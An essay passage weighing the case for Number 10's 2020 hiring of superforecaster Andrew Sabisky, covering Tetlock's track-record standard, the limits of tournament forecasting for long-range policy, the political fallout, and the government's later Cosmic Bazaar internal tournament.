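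Tetlock said forecasting tournaments are useful because they let politicians check how accurate their advisers' past predictions have been. That argument counts against the way Cummings defended the hire. He asked the public to trust a forecaster because forecasters have track records, but he did not publish Sabisky's record. Number 10 could have met Tetlock's standard by giving Sabisky's score, the number of questions behind it and the median score on the same questions. Cummings may have seen those figures privately.

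How much Sabisky's forecasting skill would have helped him depends on what the job was. If his job was to estimate the probability of events abroad, as the reports that he worked on forecasting suggest, the work was much like a forecasting tournament. Kokotajlo notes that people who did well on some kinds of question in the Good Judgment Project tended to do well on others. Atanasov and Himmelstein add that accurate forecasters tend to be good at other quantitative and logical tasks, and might be useful in other analytical work.

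His forecasting record is weaker evidence that he could give good general policy advice. The tournament's organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10 and 90 per cent, and most were resolved within a year. According to Kokotajlo, political events seem fairly predictable up to two years ahead, but much less so at five or ten. A defence review has to look at least that far ahead.

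Ministers also need to know where each option would lead, but they only see the results of the one they choose. Mellers and colleagues point out that the evidence for policy decisions often comes from conjecture about what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can score such conjectures in the usual way. Sabisky's answer about grammar schools under a Johnson government is a small example, which went untested because Johnson did not come to power at the time.

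Tetlock was cautious about the link between predicting and understanding. He told the New Statesman that astronomers could predict the positions of the stars for centuries while giving explanations that now seem absurd, whereas geophysicists can explain how the Earth's plates move but often fail to predict earthquakes. He thinks better explanations lead to better predictions "in the long run". A minister who wants to change an outcome needs to know why it is likely as well as how likely it is, and a Brier score does not measure whether a forecaster can explain why.

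Accurate forecasts can also go unused. Michael Story, a superforecaster photographed with Sabisky outside Number 10 that January, later ran the Swift Centre, which produces forecasts for decision-makers. In Telling the Future's *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts*, he said, "It's like we're firing these forecasts out into the void". A forecaster inside Number 10 might have helped get forecasts used, which is probably the best argument for hiring someone like Sabisky.

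It is not an argument for hiring Sabisky in particular. The benefit of hiring him should be judged against that of hiring another good forecaster, and Good Judgment Inc already had a group of people with the title and a documented record. About three-quarters of the original project's volunteers were American, so there were fewer British candidates, but there was at least one, Story. Unless Sabisky was much better than the alternatives, Number 10 gained little by choosing him and took on all the political damage from his views.

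Hiring Sabisky did the government considerable political damage. Kwasi Kwarteng, then a junior business minister, called his comments "offensive and racist", according to BusinessLIVE's *Top Boris Johnson adviser defends political forecaster amid racial row* (2020). For a narrow forecasting job, a defender would be partly right to say that opinions about contraception or race have no bearing on whether someone can estimate the chance of a war. But an adviser may also help decide which questions to ask and which outcomes would be good, and his values matter in those decisions even if all his probabilities are accurate.

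Adonis thought Sabisky was hired for his views. He argued that superforecasting "alone does not explain the recruitment of Sabisky", whom he saw as a younger version of Cummings, and that Cummings was using prediction to find out which right-wing ideas he could get past voters. An interest in forecasting indeed does not explain why Cummings picked a man without a published record. Adonis's main example of the method was Brexit, which he said Cummings had recognised early as a possible anti-Establishment and anti-immigrant victory. But the referendum was more than three years before Sabisky arrived, so it shows little about why Cummings chose him. Personal acquaintance or carelessness would explain the choice just as well.

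The row also threatened forecasting's reputation. Tetlock told the New Statesman it would be "unfortunate" if people associated tournaments with one political point of view, and said that a Labour government might just as easily adopt them. He had reason to worry, because Adonis, a former head of the Number 10 policy unit, admitted that he had never heard of superforecasting until Sabisky appeared.

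The British government kept using forecasters, but relied on a crowd of its own staff rather than a single recruit. In April 2020, two months after Sabisky left, it launched an internal tournament called Cosmic Bazaar, which drew more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people in its first year, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. The tournament was still running in February 2023, when INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme, announced a collaboration with it. In August 2024, the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of crowd-forecasting software.
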